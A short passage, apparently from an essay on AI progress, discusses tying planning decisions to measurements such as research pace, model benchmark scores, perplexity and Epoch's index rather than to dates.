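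A planner can also tie decisions to measurements instead of dates. The pace of research inside the companies should change first, then the scores of released models, and finally world output. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measurement that companies could share for their new models. It describes how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could still show progress after models had mastered a test's hardest questions, but it covers only the first stage of training and would miss later improvements.

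A planner could also use the same measurements to decide when to relax, though that decision needs more caution. If Epoch's index stayed flat for a year, that would be a good reason to look for the bottleneck and find out what could remove it.
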